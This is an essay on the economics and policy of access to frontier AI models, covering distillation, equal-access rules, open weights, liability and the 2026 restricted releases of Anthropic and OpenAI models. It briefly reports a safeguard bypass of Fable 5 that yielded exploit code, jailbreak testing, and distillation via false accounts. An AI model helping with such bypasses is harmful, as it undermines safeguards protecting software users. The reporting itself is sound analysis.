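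Limits on distillation also protect the developer's profits. A cheap copy forces prices down, so users gain what the developer loses, and more people can afford the service. The terms of service go further than security requires, because they forbid copying by any competitor, including one that would keep every safeguard. Preventing copies may still benefit society, since profits pay for training, but a developer needs only so much protection. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $250 million a month until a copy appears. If the copy appears after six months, the developer loses $500 million, and it wouldn't have built the model had it expected this. If the copy appears after a year, the developer makes $1 billion. Delaying the copy for another year would add $3 billion to the developer's income, even though the model would have been built without it.

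In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected that secrecy and intellectual property law wouldn't keep capable competitors out for long. They thought control of things that are hard to copy, such as chips, private data and a large user base, would protect established firms instead. If they are right, successful distillation threatens the leading developers less than it first appears, and the case for strict limits has to rest more on security.

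Some measures against copying also burden honest users. Anthropic responded partly with stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers had often used these routes to open false accounts. Students, security defenders and small firms are among those with the most to gain from broad access. Looking for the repetitive patterns of a copying campaign should burden them less than demanding proof of identity from everyone, although copiers will try to disguise the patterns.

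### Rules for equal access

Several proposals would stop suppliers from using access to disadvantage their competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid suppliers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, or from cutting off a customer for competing with them. They compare AI models with railways, telegraphs and telephones, which governments required to serve customers on equal terms. The EU's Digital Markets Act already puts such duties on some large technology platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

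Besanson would apply similar duties only where there is evidence of discrimination, and only to suppliers that compete widely with customers who depend on them and can't easily leave. The supplier would have to give outside apps about the same service as its own apps. An auditor could check this by sending identical requests through both routes at the same time of day and comparing speed and errors. The comparison would never be exact, because a supplier's own app may store common answers or use extra software that outsiders don't have.

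Besanson would therefore allow some difference. Another reason to allow it is that a supplier may invest less in its model if it can't earn anything extra from its own apps. Besanson suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 but doesn't derive it. In the worked example, the difference is 0.03 (0.105 − 0.075), which this tolerance would allow.

A supplier can undercut its rivals even if it charges them all the same price. Suppose it charges every coding tool $15 per customer for its model and sells its own tool for $16. A rival with $4 of other costs per customer has to charge at least $19 to break even. The supplier may accept a small margin on its own tool because it receives the $15 whichever tool the customer buys. A regulator would have to compare the fee with the price of the supplier's own tool, as well as with what other customers pay.

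A regulator enforcing a ban on cutting off competitors would also have to judge motives. Anthropic dropped Windsurf mainly because it expected OpenAI to buy the company. The ban would forbid cutting off access for that reason, but would probably allow it for Anthropic's other reason, a shortage of computing power. The regulator would need to see how much capacity Anthropic had and why other coding tools got some of it. If OpenAI said it was ending the Cursor contract because of broken promises, the regulator would have to decide whether this was the real reason.

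Besanson proposes that a company offering a model only to partners should publish its reason for the restriction, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state what has to happen before a wider release. Publishing the reason and the conditions for release takes little effort and gives no one else access to the model. Admitting everyone with a legitimate need is riskier, because each new partner is another place from which the model might leak or spread. Besanson judged that Anthropic had met all three requirements for Mythos Preview by April 2026, though the company's promise of a wider release depended on safeguards that Anthropic itself would assess.

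The main economic objection to forced access is that it reduces the reward for building a model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion and would earn $2.4 billion in fees, plus $1 billion because the developer favours its own apps. Equal treatment removes the $1 billion but brings in $300 million more from rivals, so the developer would lose $300 million and doesn't build the model. If fees alone would bring in $3.5 billion, it builds the model either way.

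App makers also have to invest, and they invest less if a supplier can ruin them. Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to mostly make apps on top of a few companies' models, and worry that this dependence will discourage innovation in the industries that use AI. So a rule against refusing or degrading access could raise investment in apps while lowering it in models. Besanson estimates that discrimination costs society between $35 billion and $95 billion a year, but this assumes a loss of $8 to $25 per user, which nobody has measured.

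The security objection is harder to answer, since a supplier that must serve everyone may have to serve someone who intends to copy or misuse the model. Besanson's rules allow refusals to prevent abuse, but the supplier usually has most of the evidence and a stake in how others interpret it. A workable rule might let the supplier cut off access immediately when it suspects an attack or large-scale copying, but require it to show its evidence to a regulator soon afterwards. The law could at least require long notice in ordinary commercial disputes. Cursor had eleven weeks to find other models and negotiate, while Windsurf had less than a week.

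## How competition changes the choice

A customer who can easily switch suppliers needs less protection from any one of them, so competition reduces the need for equal-access rules. It usually widens access, because a developer that withholds its model loses sales to others that don't. But competition also lowers what a developer can earn by selling access, and if those earnings fall far enough, the developer may earn more by keeping the model for its own products.

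### Whether every developer might refuse to sell

A simple game from an online discussion of Forethought's paper on merging AGI projects shows how several developers might all withhold their models. In one version, five developers have equally good models. Opening a model to customers costs $10 million, for things like watching for misuse and handling requests. A developer that is the only seller takes $100 million. If two or more sell, competition drives the price down to the cost of running the model, and each loses its $10 million.

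All five developers would lose money if they all sold, so each might prefer to stay out. But an outcome where nobody sells isn't stable in a single round, because any developer could enter and gain $90 million. An outcome with one seller is stable, because a second would lose $10 million by entering, but the game doesn't determine which developer will be the seller.

If the developers can't agree on that, each may sell with some probability *p*. In equilibrium, selling must be exactly as good as staying out, so the chance that the other four stay out, multiplied by $100 million, must equal the $10 million cost:

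> 100 × (1 − *p*)^4 = 10

This gives a *p* of about 0.44. The chance that nobody sells is about 6%, that one developer sells is 22%, and that two or more sell is 72%. As the number of developers grows, the chance that nobody sells rises from 1% with two developers towards 10%, because each developer becomes more cautious.

Developers that face the same choice every year could threaten to punish any developer that sells its model. With these payoffs the threat would not deter anyone, because a developer that withholds its model earns nothing and so has nothing to lose. Developers can all keep withholding their models only if doing so is profitable in itself, for example because each earns money from private uses that would end once anyone could buy an equally good model.

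Suppose a developer that starts selling while the other four withhold makes $90 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the others start selling too. If each year's profit counts for 10% less than the previous year's, all five will keep withholding only if private use is worth at least $9 million a year to each of them. If there is also a one-in-four chance each year that an outsider releases an equally good model, the figure rises to about $29 million. The others must also be willing to enter the market as punishment, even though entering costs them $10 million. An explicit agreement to withhold would normally break competition law.

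It therefore seems unlikely that every developer will keep refusing to sell access. The leading developers have already paid most of what it costs to offer their models to customers, and the first to sell may keep many of its customers after rivals catch up. Open models are also only months behind, so an outsider could end the arrangement at any time.

### How far ahead the leader is

A single developer might still withhold its model. In July 2026, Big Technology argued that the best strategy depends on the size of the lead. One or two developers far ahead of the rest should sell their models at a high markup. Several developers with equally good models should sell products built on them. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models. The newsletter said that five, six or seven developers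 might soon be tied for the best model, partly because Chinese developers publish strong models and partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX care less about making a profit on their models.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's best model is worth $9 million a year to each of 1,000 software companies. Rivals sell their models at cost, so the developer can charge each company at most cost plus the difference in value between its own model and the best rival model.

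| Developer's lead | Value of the best rival model to each company | Most the developer can earn by selling its model | Extra profit from keeping it for its own products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $0 | $0 |
| Narrow | $8 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Long | $2 million | $7 billion | $5 billion |

A developer with a narrow lead can earn more by keeping its model to make its own products than by selling access to it. Many buyers choose the best product, so a small advantage might win most of a market, while a slightly better model earns only a slightly higher access fee.

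The argument is weaker when the leading developer is far ahead, because it could sell its second-best model at a high price and still keep the best one. It would withhold everything if its own products brought in more than $7 billion, which is more likely if AI lets it enter new industries cheaply. The software companies would then lose up to $7 billion of value a year, compared with $1 billion if the lead were narrow. Competition may not stop a leader from withholding its newest model, but it limits how much everyone else loses.

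### When competition pushes prices down to cost

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to leave developers little profit from selling access to models. They start from the Bertrand paradox. If two firms sell the same thing and have the same costs, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. If a model costs each firm $1 per million tokens to run and one charges $1.50, the other can win every customer by charging $1.49. The first then has the same reason to charge $1.48.

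Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits this theory unusually well. At least three companies make similar leading models at similar cost, each can serve the whole market, and customers can switch easily. These companies would also struggle to jointly keep prices high while others sell slightly weaker models cheaply.

Developers also have to recover their investment. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years at a 5% net profit margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output.

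They expect developers to seek profit from products that customers find hard to leave. An assistant that has stored a company's documents, past conversations and ways of working is harder to replace than a model that answers each request separately. Employees may also get used to one assistant and become less skilled at working without it. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to switch, while airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as net profit.

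Competition could therefore make models cheap but also encourage developers to make their products hard to leave. A developer that depends more on its own products also has more reason to give competing apps worse service. Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, predicts that leading developers will let their sales of direct model access decline to protect their more profitable products.

Scarce chips could delay all this, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it can't serve the customers it wins. In the earlier subscription example, two developers with unlimited chips would undercut each other until the price fell to $10, and 90 people would subscribe. If each had chips for only 30 subscribers, both would charge $40, and 60 people would subscribe. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarcity to keep developers' margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur think new data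 centres and better algorithms will end the scarcity.

Some evidence suggests that customers don't yet see models as interchangeable. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the study compared different models, and expensive models are often better, so customers might respond more strongly if the price of a single model changed.

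But more recently, Fortune (2026) reported that the share of usage going to leading models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The chief economist of Ramp, which tracks business spending, thought the market was starting to treat tokens as a commodity, like salt or wheat. These figures cover only about a month, so the decline may not last.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a job that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later. But running the newest leading models on such tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models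 were larger and did more computing before they answered.

Users therefore pay much less for last year's best abilities, but may pay more for the newest. Competition seems to explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing closed models with open ones, whose prices include little markup for competition to reduce. They attributed the largest part of the fall to better algorithms, which cut costs by about two-thirds each year. Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that developers' profit margins are shrinking.

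The longest comparisons show the largest price drops. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold drop. GPT-3 was the leading model of its day and Gemini 2.0 Flash is a budget model, though Gemini is far more capable.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower decline across the whole market. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu estimated that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. The adjusted price didn't fall between January and July 2026.

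Gundlach and colleagues track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, while Zhu's index covers both cheap and expensive models. Buyers who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model will therefore save more than Zhu's index suggests. Those who stay with one model will save much less, because developers rarely changed the price of a model already on sale.

Researchers also disagree about whether completing a task is getting cheaper. If the price per token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more. Zhu's data don't show that the quality-adjusted price per task has fallen. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing a given task has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023. Zhu's data are too limited to test that estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that matter most for it and only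 a single measurement of token use, from mid-2026.

Total spending can't settle the dispute either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Customers may have used models for more work, chosen models that use more tokens for the same work, or both.

### Why some developers give their models away

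A company can profit from giving away a model if it sells something people use with the model. Suppose a cloud company spends $30 per customer on the computing to run an AI model, and customers will pay $100 for the model and computing together. If they must buy the model from another developer for $50, the cloud company can charge at most $50 for computing and earns $20 per customer. If it publishes an equally good model for free, it can charge up to $100 and earn $70. With ten million customers, that is an extra $500 million, which could easily pay for training the model.

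The free model also takes business from the developer that was charging $50. That developer would have to cut its price to keep its customers, so even people who never used the free model would gain. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes something like this in China, where DeepSeek's cheap models have reportedly held down other developers' prices since early 2025. The cloud company's gain lasts only if it has some advantage over other providers. Otherwise, those providers can rent out the same free model and push the price of computing down towards $30.

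*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews other motives for publishing a model. A company may want its technology to become the standard, show off its skill, or learn from outsiders who improve the model. Habibi argues that the last motive is strongest for companies that own a middling share of the products that could use the model. A company with a small share has few products to improve, so it would rather charge for access. A company that owns nearly all such products can improve the model mostly by itself. Even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the products that could use a language model, so they may still gain by publishing.

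A model's lead over its competitors also affects whether it is released openly. Habibi found that a model that scored 10 points higher than the best existing open one, on a 100-point test, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Strong open competitors can therefore lead to more openness, because the next developer has less to earn by keeping its model closed. OpenAI, for example, openly released two smaller models in August 2025 but kept its best ones closed.

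### What openness earns

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure the return on openness. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They gave each model an openness score between 0 and 1, based on six features such as its weights, licence and training data. They then counted how many developers built on it each month and estimated:

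> effect of openness on adoption = 6.453 − 14.923 × *quality*

Quality is also scored from 0 to 1. At the median quality of 0.169, adding 0.1 to a model's openness score raises its adoption by about 48%, relative to using none of these models. Above a quality of about 0.43, more openness lowers adoption. At the highest quality in the data, 0.575, the same increase in openness lowers adoption by about 19%. This may be because few people have the hardware to run the strongest models themselves, which makes being able to download them less useful.

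Jamison and Yu worked out what rewards would have made the developers' choices profitable. Immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost of openness, so most of the reward had to come later. Only Qwen had a clearly positive immediate return. In their economic model, the later reward comes from outside developers whose fixes and experiments help the owner improve its next AI model. A hundred more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next AI model's quality.

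Jamison and Yu inferred these future rewards from what the companies chose to do. If a company published a model out of conviction, or by mistake, this method would treat the decision as evidence of a large expected profit. The calculation is also inconsistent, because they assumed an immediate return of 2.5 per adopter to estimate the costs of openness, but their final estimate of that return was 0.03. They tried to repeat the calculation until the two figures agreed, but the results were unstable. The study covers only open models, so it can't show how much the same companies would have earned by keeping theirs closed.

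### Openness as a way to keep customers

The prospect of a new competitor can make a developer either more open or less. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that sells access to an app maker before a rival arrives. The developer chooses a fee and a level of openness. More openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the app maker uses it more and learns how to work with it. But the information that the developer discloses also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. When both models cost the same to use, the app maker stays if:

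> *k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

Here *Q* is how much the app maker used the model in the first period, *k* is how much that experience lowers its later costs, and *η* is the developer's openness. One of the paper's illustrations caps openness at 1.5 and yields three strategies.

| Value of experience (*k*) | Strategy | First fee | Openness | App maker's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | *Harvest* | High | 1.5 | Moves to the rival |
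| 0.19 to 0.24 | *Defend* | High | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | *Dominate* | Low | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

When experience is worth little, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it charges a high fee while it can and has no reason to limit openness. When experience is worth somewhat more, the developer keeps the customer by disclosing less. When experience is worth a lot, a low fee encourages so much early use that the developer can be fairly open and still keep the customer.

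A law that required full openness could backfire in the third case. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would stop charging a low fee to build loyalty. With *k* at 0.26 in the illustration, the app maker's early use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an *openness trap*. With *k* at 0.25, however, the same law raises welfare by about 6%. The law does harm only when *k* is above about 0.257, in the top 4% of the range that the model allows. The trap can disappear if the app maker's experience is also useful with other models. Regulators should expect developers to change their prices in response to such a law, but these results are little reason to oppose openness rules in general.

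### When outsiders bear the harm

Xu and colleagues' welfare total covers developers, app makers and users, but not outsiders whom misuse of the AI might harm. A developer that also ignores outsiders may publish a model that it should have kept private. Suppose publishing the weights would earn a cloud company $300 million and benefit users by $500 million, but cause $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Society would lose $200 million, yet the company would still publish unless it had to pay for more than 30% of the harm.

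More developers mean more chances for such a mistake. If five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will. The others can't undo the release by keeping their own models private.

Legal liability would make developers pay for some or all of the harm they cause. Full liability would stop the $1 billion release, but it could also stop a release that benefits society. If the expected harm were $600 million, publishing would bring society a net gain of $200 million, but a developer liable for all of the harm would lose $300 million.

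| Expected harm | Society's net gain | Developer's gain with no liability | With 37.5% liability | With full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $200 million | $300 million | $75 million | −$300 million |
| $1 billion | −$200 million | $300 million | −$75 million | −$700 million |

The developer makes the right choice in both cases if it pays for 37.5% of the harm, because it also receives 37.5% of the benefits ($300 million out of $800 million). But if competition from other cloud providers cut the developer's income to $100 million and users gained the other $200 million, the same liability would stop it from publishing even in the first case.

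Partial liability also weakens the incentive to make a model safer. A safeguard that costs $100 million and prevents $200 million of harm is worthwhile for society, but it saves a developer liable for 37.5% of the harm only $75 million. A government could impose full liability and pay developers for the benefits they bring to others, but it would have to estimate those benefits.

Even full liability can't make a company pay more than it has. A 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $50 billion could lose at most that much, so its expected bill is only $500 million, or 5% of the harm, and it would still publish for a profit of $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could cover such a loss, but for the largest disasters a government would probably have to set limits before release.

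Courts would also have to decide who caused the harm, which is harder with open weights because the developer has no record of what people do with their copies. If the attacker could have used any of five similar open models, each developer could argue that its release made no difference. A court that accepted this argument would hold none of them liable, even though the attack might have been impossible if none of them had released their models.

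## What the restricted releases of 2026 show

Between April and September 2026, AI developers and the US government restricted access to several of the strongest new models. They usually cited security, but a shortage of chips or a wish for exclusive profits could have led to similar restrictions.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic said it had no plans to offer its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

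Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, then set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic set no end date, and a wider release had to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers.

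On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. RTTNews named Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the newcomers. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

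One week later, Anthropic released such a model to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a single underlying model sold under two names. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so the public had access to most of the new model class's capabilities after a nine-week wait.

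Anthropic alone decided that the safeguards were good enough. They may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have lowered its standard. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and hadn't found one, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

### The order of 12 June

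Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

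The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in writing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these tests were sound, this bypass added almost no risk.

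Officials had a reasonable case for acting before they knew that. Suppose withdrawing the model for 18 days costs users $500 million, and a serious bypass would cause $20 billion of damage before anyone fixed it. If officials think there is a 5% chance that the bypass is serious, the withdrawal avoids $1 billion of expected damage and is worthwhile, even if the bypass later turns out to be harmless. At 1%, it avoids only $200 million and does more harm than good. A three-day withdrawal would cost about $83 million, so it would be worthwhile even at 1%, provided three days were enough to check the report. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could do the same thing, and officials could have tested that claim quickly.

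The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department said Anthropic had worked with it to address the risks. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls on both models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Some Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5.

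By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* credits the tighter safeguards and the promise of early access with ending the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

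Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, developers could release hardly any new models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also criticised the government's action.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Argon

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to vetted partners. OpenAI gave about 20 government-cleared companies a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and released the model to the public on 9 July. OpenAI complied with the request but said that government vetting of customers shouldn't become the default.

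Thirteen days is too short for most companies to gain much from having a model first. But if a preview lasted six months, a place on the government's list could decide which of two competitors survived. Companies would then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who wrote the list.

In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of its own scale for cyber risk. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month, also with restricted access at first. A company could restrict early access for almost any motive, so we can learn little about Google's motive from the Argon case alone.

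### What would tell the motives apart

A developer worried about misuse should be able to say in advance what would make a wider release safe. One protecting exclusive profits would rather not commit itself, because it will want to keep access restricted for as long as those profits last. The developer's motive should also affect which users it chooses: the best partners for safety are those whose repairs protect the most other people, including the developer's competitors, while the most profitable are those who pay well and don't compete with it.

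Restrictions caused by government pressure should reflect the government's concerns, such as nationality, and end when officials are satisfied. If the cause is scarce chips, the restrictions should limit how much people use a model, largely regardless of who they are or what they ask.

Anthropic limited access to Fable 5 for both safety and capacity reasons. Safety filters blocked certain subjects for everyone, however much they paid. Anthropic also planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June because it was unsure whether it could meet demand, while customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. OpenAI likewise blocked advanced hacking requests to Astra for safety reasons and paused new $200 subscriptions because it lacked capacity.

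| Restriction | Condition for ending it | How users were chosen | Competitors admitted | Weaknesses fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Better safeguards, with no date | By the importance of their software | Google and Microsoft | Some |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | By nationality | Unclear | Anthropic blocked the reported bypass |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Unclear | By government clearance | Unclear | Unclear |
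| Full cyber access to Astra | Unclear | A small group of testers | Unclear | Unclear |

The restricted release of Mythos Preview fits a safety motive best. Scarcity may have contributed, since Anthropic was short of chips that spring and the model was expensive. But a developer that only lacked chips could have sold the model to anyone at a high price, and would have had little reason to give away $100 million of use. By Besanson's measures of foreclosure, the arrangement deserves a closer look, but those measures can't show why Anthropic chose it, and the partners included two competitors, Google and Microsoft.

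The prices are also evidence against a simple profit motive. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. If it had been selling exclusivity, it would have charged more for Mythos 5.

Anthropic could still benefit in other ways. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and disputed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code for flaws. By November it ran on Mythos 5.2, the latest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This may be a safe way to share the model's abilities, because Anthropic controls what the tool does. But it also gives Anthropic's product an advantage over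 other scanners unless their makers can build on Mythos 5.2 at the same price and with the same features.

The June order fits a national-security motive better than a general effort to prevent misuse, because it barred a hospital in Britain but not a criminal in Ohio. The order ended after both a technical repair and new promises to the government, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Judging the GPT-5.6 preview would require the list of 20 companies and the reasons each was cleared. If most were large suppliers of software or infrastructure, the case for a safety motive would be much stronger.

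### Whether defenders used the time

Glasswing is the best test so far of a defender-first window. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

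By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that over 9,300 patches had been released so far, equal to roughly 7% of the total flaws. The partner figures came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thought the true number of flaws was at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the 33 that answered were the heaviest users.

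The public record is more detailed for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows that few findings had reached the final stage by 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
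| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Of those reports, 3,225 had no outside review before maintainers received them, so some may have been mistaken. Anthropic had confirmed many more flaws but hadn't yet had the capacity to report them.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave a much lower figure of 217 fixes, based on work by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. That figure comes from a separate Anthropic ledger that lists individual findings. In early September, the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421 patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, couldn't reconcile the two. Over the next eight weeks or so, the ledger's count rose by 15 and the dashboard's by 208.

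Even at the higher figure of 208 patches in eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. Some of those may not be worth fixing, and the pace could improve. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic first suggested. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Those reports came from a free Anthropic scanner that sends its findings without human review, so they are a poor test of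 Anthropic's claim that 94% of reviewed findings were real. But they do show how much checking maintainers have to do.

VulnCheck found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. VulnCheck favours the first explanation, but the number fits both.

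The window could have prevented much of the damage even if only a small share of the flaws were patched, because some flaws are far more dangerous than others. Suppose attackers could do $10 billion of damage with 100 flaws, and 12 of them, in the most widely used programs, account for $6 billion. Fixing those 12 would prevent 60% of the damage if users install the updates. Anthropic gave priority to serious flaws, so the patched ones probably matter more than average, but nobody has published an estimate of the damage the patches prevented.

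Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers can handle outside reports. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two sets of flaws differ in severity, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the models, but they do suggest that giving many organisations a good model can sometimes do more for defence than giving a few the best one.

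Anthropic has since concluded that secrecy protects unpatched software for less time than it used to. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same flaws (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). A shorter deadline may get maintainers to patch faster. But some serious flaws have already gone unpatched for more than 90 days, and publishing the details would also help attackers. Anthropic will allow more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

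### Who was still shut out

In the 85 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Fable 5's return on 1 July, the public could use a model of that class for only about three days. Access to general-purpose models then widened quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public on 9 July, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. Most users went without the newest models for a few weeks, but could still use slightly older ones.

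Access for advanced security work stayed narrow for longer. From October, security teams could apply to an Anthropic programme with three levels. The lowest covers defensive work, such as investigating attacks, and is also open to qualified researchers and open-source maintainers. The middle level, for organisations only, adds authorised test attacks. The highest allows tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each applicant for it. An electricity company outside the United States may therefore need the US government's approval to test its own network with the best available tool.

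By November, filters on models already on sale had replaced secrecy as the barrier to advanced cyber capabilities. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3% at rediscovering known flaws, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anyone could buy Opus 5.5, but only vetted users could get it with reduced cyber safeguards. This approach sacrifices far fewer benefits than withholding a whole model, because it leaves nearly all other uses available.

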